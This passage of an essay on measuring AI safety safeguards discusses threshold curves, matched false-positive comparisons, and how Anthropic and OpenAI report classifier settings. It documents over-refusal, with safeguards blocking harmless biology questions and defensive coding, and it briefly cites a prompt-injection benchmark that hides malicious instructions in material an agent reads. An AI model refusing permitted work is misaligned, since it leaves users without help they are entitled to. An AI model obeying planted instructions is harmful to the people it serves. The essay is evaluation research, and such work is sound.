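Authors who report a single point can still try twenty settings in private and print the best. They can avoid this by committing to a rule for choosing the point, as Raj did with accuracy budgets, and keeping that point even if it fails the final test. Most of Raj's settings under the strictest budget did fail, and choosing new settings after the test would have hidden some of those failures. Publishing a curve alongside a point chosen this way lets readers compare it with the alternatives.

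The last objection is that a regulator has to approve or reject a definite system, and a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use) has to reach a definite conclusion. OpenAI says an internal report on Astra's safeguards informed its leaders' judgement that the safeguards were sufficient for launch. A whole curve can't be judged sufficient or insufficient, because it includes settings that nobody would approve.

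Approval should therefore rest on a fixed setting. But it is hard to know how far to trust an approval without knowing how the intervention performs at nearby settings. Shire and Kim found that a model update can halve a filter's detection at an unchanged threshold. A safety case is stronger if a small shift in scores would reduce detection only slightly, and the curve around the chosen threshold provides evidence of whether it would.

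### Matching methods at an agreed cost

A compromise is to set every method to the same level of side effects, fixed in advance, and compare them there. Each method then needs only one in-depth test, and authors can't choose the level after seeing the results. Cunningham and colleagues matched two of their filter designs this way before red-teaming began.

The choice of level can still favour one method, as this invented comparison of two filters shows.

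| False positive rate | Attacks caught by filter P | Attacks caught by filter Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5% | 70% | 70% |
| 1% | 75% | 90% |

P's developer could propose matching at 0.1% and win by 20 points, while Q's developer could propose matching at 1% and win by 15. Fixing the level in advance wouldn't prevent this, because each developer could already know from earlier tests where their own filter does well.

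The intended use should therefore determine the level. Suppose a service handles a million harmless conversations a day and its staff can review 2,000 false alarms a day, so the highest acceptable false positive rate is 0.2%. Linear interpolation between the measured points gives a catch rate at that level of 62.5% of attacks for P and 47.5% for Q, so P is the better choice. If the staff could review 8,000 false alarms a day, the limit would be 0.8%, and Q would be better because it would catch 82% of attacks and P would catch 73%.

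Research is often not meant for a particular service. In that case, matching at two or three levels that cover the plausible range would be a better compromise than matching at one. In the example, results at 0.1% and 1% are enough to show that the curves cross, though not exactly where.

Matching also equalises only the side effect researchers chose. Two filters with the same false positive rate may still need very different amounts of computation, or block different groups of users.

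### What different questions need

A claim that one method is better than another needs curves or a matched comparison. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) tested four training methods and best-of-n on qualities such as factual accuracy and safety. They conclude that PPO and DPO lead on safety and that ORPO, which trains without a reference policy, is the weakest of the four. These results describe the particular models they trained, and the ranking applies to the methods in general only if it also holds at other strengths.

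The safety score combines three measures: how often a model answers harmful requests, how often it refuses harmless ones, and a broader judgement of harmlessness. Two models could get similar scores with quite different mixtures of caution and permissiveness. The best-of-n results use n = 16. The same 16 answers could have been used to calculate results for every smaller n, giving part of a strength curve without generating more text.

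Developers deciding whether to launch a system need to fix its operating point and test it on data they did not use to choose that point. If the system fails, they can change the setting, but they then need new data for the next test, because the failed test has influenced the new choice. Results for other methods don't affect whether this system meets its limits.

A developer choosing a setting needs to see what each setting would gain and lose, then check the chosen one on fresh data.

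### How laboratories report their settings

The 2026 documents from Anthropic and OpenAI give results for more than one setting of some safeguards. They mostly explain in words how the companies chose those settings.

Anthropic's classifiers have a "safety margin", a band of harmless or low-risk requests that they block as a precaution. Anthropic can adjust its size and made it larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. At launch, Anthropic said that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model safely and quickly, and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This average is a poor guide to how the safeguards affected particular groups of users, because Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. It judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

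This account clearly describes a choice between operating points, but readers can't use it to check the choice. Anthropic reports how much the later biology update reduced blocked requests and includes a diagram of the classifier's boundary moving. On detection, it says only that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content (research that could be used for good or harm). Retraining may have shifted the curve, moved the classifier along it, or both. Detection rates from before and after the update would help distinguish these possibilities.

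For Fable 5.1, Anthropic again chose a wider margin in cybersecurity, because the model is more capable there and the classifiers still need work. The new classifiers blocked less defensive coding than Fable 5's did, but more than Opus 5's. One chart compares how many harmful cybersecurity requests the classifiers catch when each model has its own deployed safeguards. That is the right comparison for a customer choosing between products, but it doesn't show which classifier is better, because the margins differ.

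OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra achieved a "Pareto improvement", meaning that it handled harmful requests more safely and refused fewer harmless ones. The system card plots these two measures against each other for Astra and earlier models, which is much more informative than reporting a safety score alone.

The improvement did not extend to every subject. The next table gives biology results from OpenAI's own tests of the models and from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. SecureBio tested configurations with safeguards.

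| Measure | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: severe requests, safety score | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| OpenAI: dual-use requests, safety score | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| OpenAI: harmless requests, score for not over-refusing | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.978 |
| SecureBio: requests it wanted refused, share refused | not given | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| SecureBio: harmless requests, share allowed | not given | 99% | 95.3% |

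On OpenAI's measures, Astra dominates GPT-5.5 but not GPT-5.6 Sol, which over-refused less. OpenAI acknowledges that over-refusal got slightly worse. In SecureBio's test, the share of harmless requests refused rose from 1% to 4.7%.

The signal detection formulas from the first section give a rough idea of whether the curve shifted. On SecureBio's figures, d′ is about 2.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.6 for Astra, while the criterion c falls from 0.95 to 0.36. Astra, the newer system, looks more willing to refuse but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. OpenAI's scores for severe and harmless requests suggest a real shift, with d′ rising from about 3.9 to 4.9 if we treat the scores as refusal rates. These calculations are crude because they assume normal distributions and depend heavily on small error rates. Still, they show why a single pair of rates for each system doesn't settle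 whether the curve shifted, and why an external test is valuable.

The stricter boundary that Astra can apply in high-risk settings has a safety score of 0.977 in biology but no accompanying over-refusal score, so readers can't tell how much legitimate work it prevents. The score also isn't directly comparable with those in the table, because the stricter boundary covers a wider set of dual-use requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned in general terms that the launch safeguards would cause more friction than the company ultimately intended.

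Both companies sometimes note that a safety gain may be partly a move along a curve. OpenAI says that some of the higher jailbreak-resistance scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, may reflect a broader tendency to refuse. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

The Astra card also contains a different kind of curve, which shows how well a fixed defence holds up as an attacker makes more attempts. On one external benchmark, which hides malicious instructions in material that an agent reads, the estimated chance of at least one successful attack in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These curves are valuable for certifying a deployed system, but they don't show what a stricter or looser defence would have achieved.

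Independent evaluators face a related choice, because safeguards can lower a model's measured ability. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 handed about 8% of the tasks in one index to a weaker model, and the evaluator, Artificial Analysis, included those answers in a single blended score. Vals AI instead published two sets of scores, one that included the weaker model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. The two sets show how the safeguards affect measured ability, which a blended score can't.

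### A compact report

Half a page is enough to report both a curve and a definite point. A report on filter P, continuing the invented example, would contain four things:

- The curve: detection and false positive rates at several thresholds, with the counts behind them and the values of all other settings. It would also mark which results come from live attacks and which from replays.
- The chosen point: the exact threshold, with an expected false positive rate of 0.2% and expected detection of 62.5%.
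- The reason for it, written down before the final test: staff can review 2,000 false alarms a day, and this threshold catches the most attacks within that limit.
- The held-out result: P flagged 46 of 20,000 fresh harmless conversations (0.23%) and caught 244 of 400 fresh attacks (61%).

P produced 46 false alarms in 20,000 conversations, slightly over its limit of 40. If the true false-alarm rate were 0.2%, chance alone would produce 46 or more about one time in five, so the result is only weak evidence that the threshold is too strict. The developers should report this result unchanged. If they decide to raise the threshold anyway, they need to test the new threshold on new conversations.
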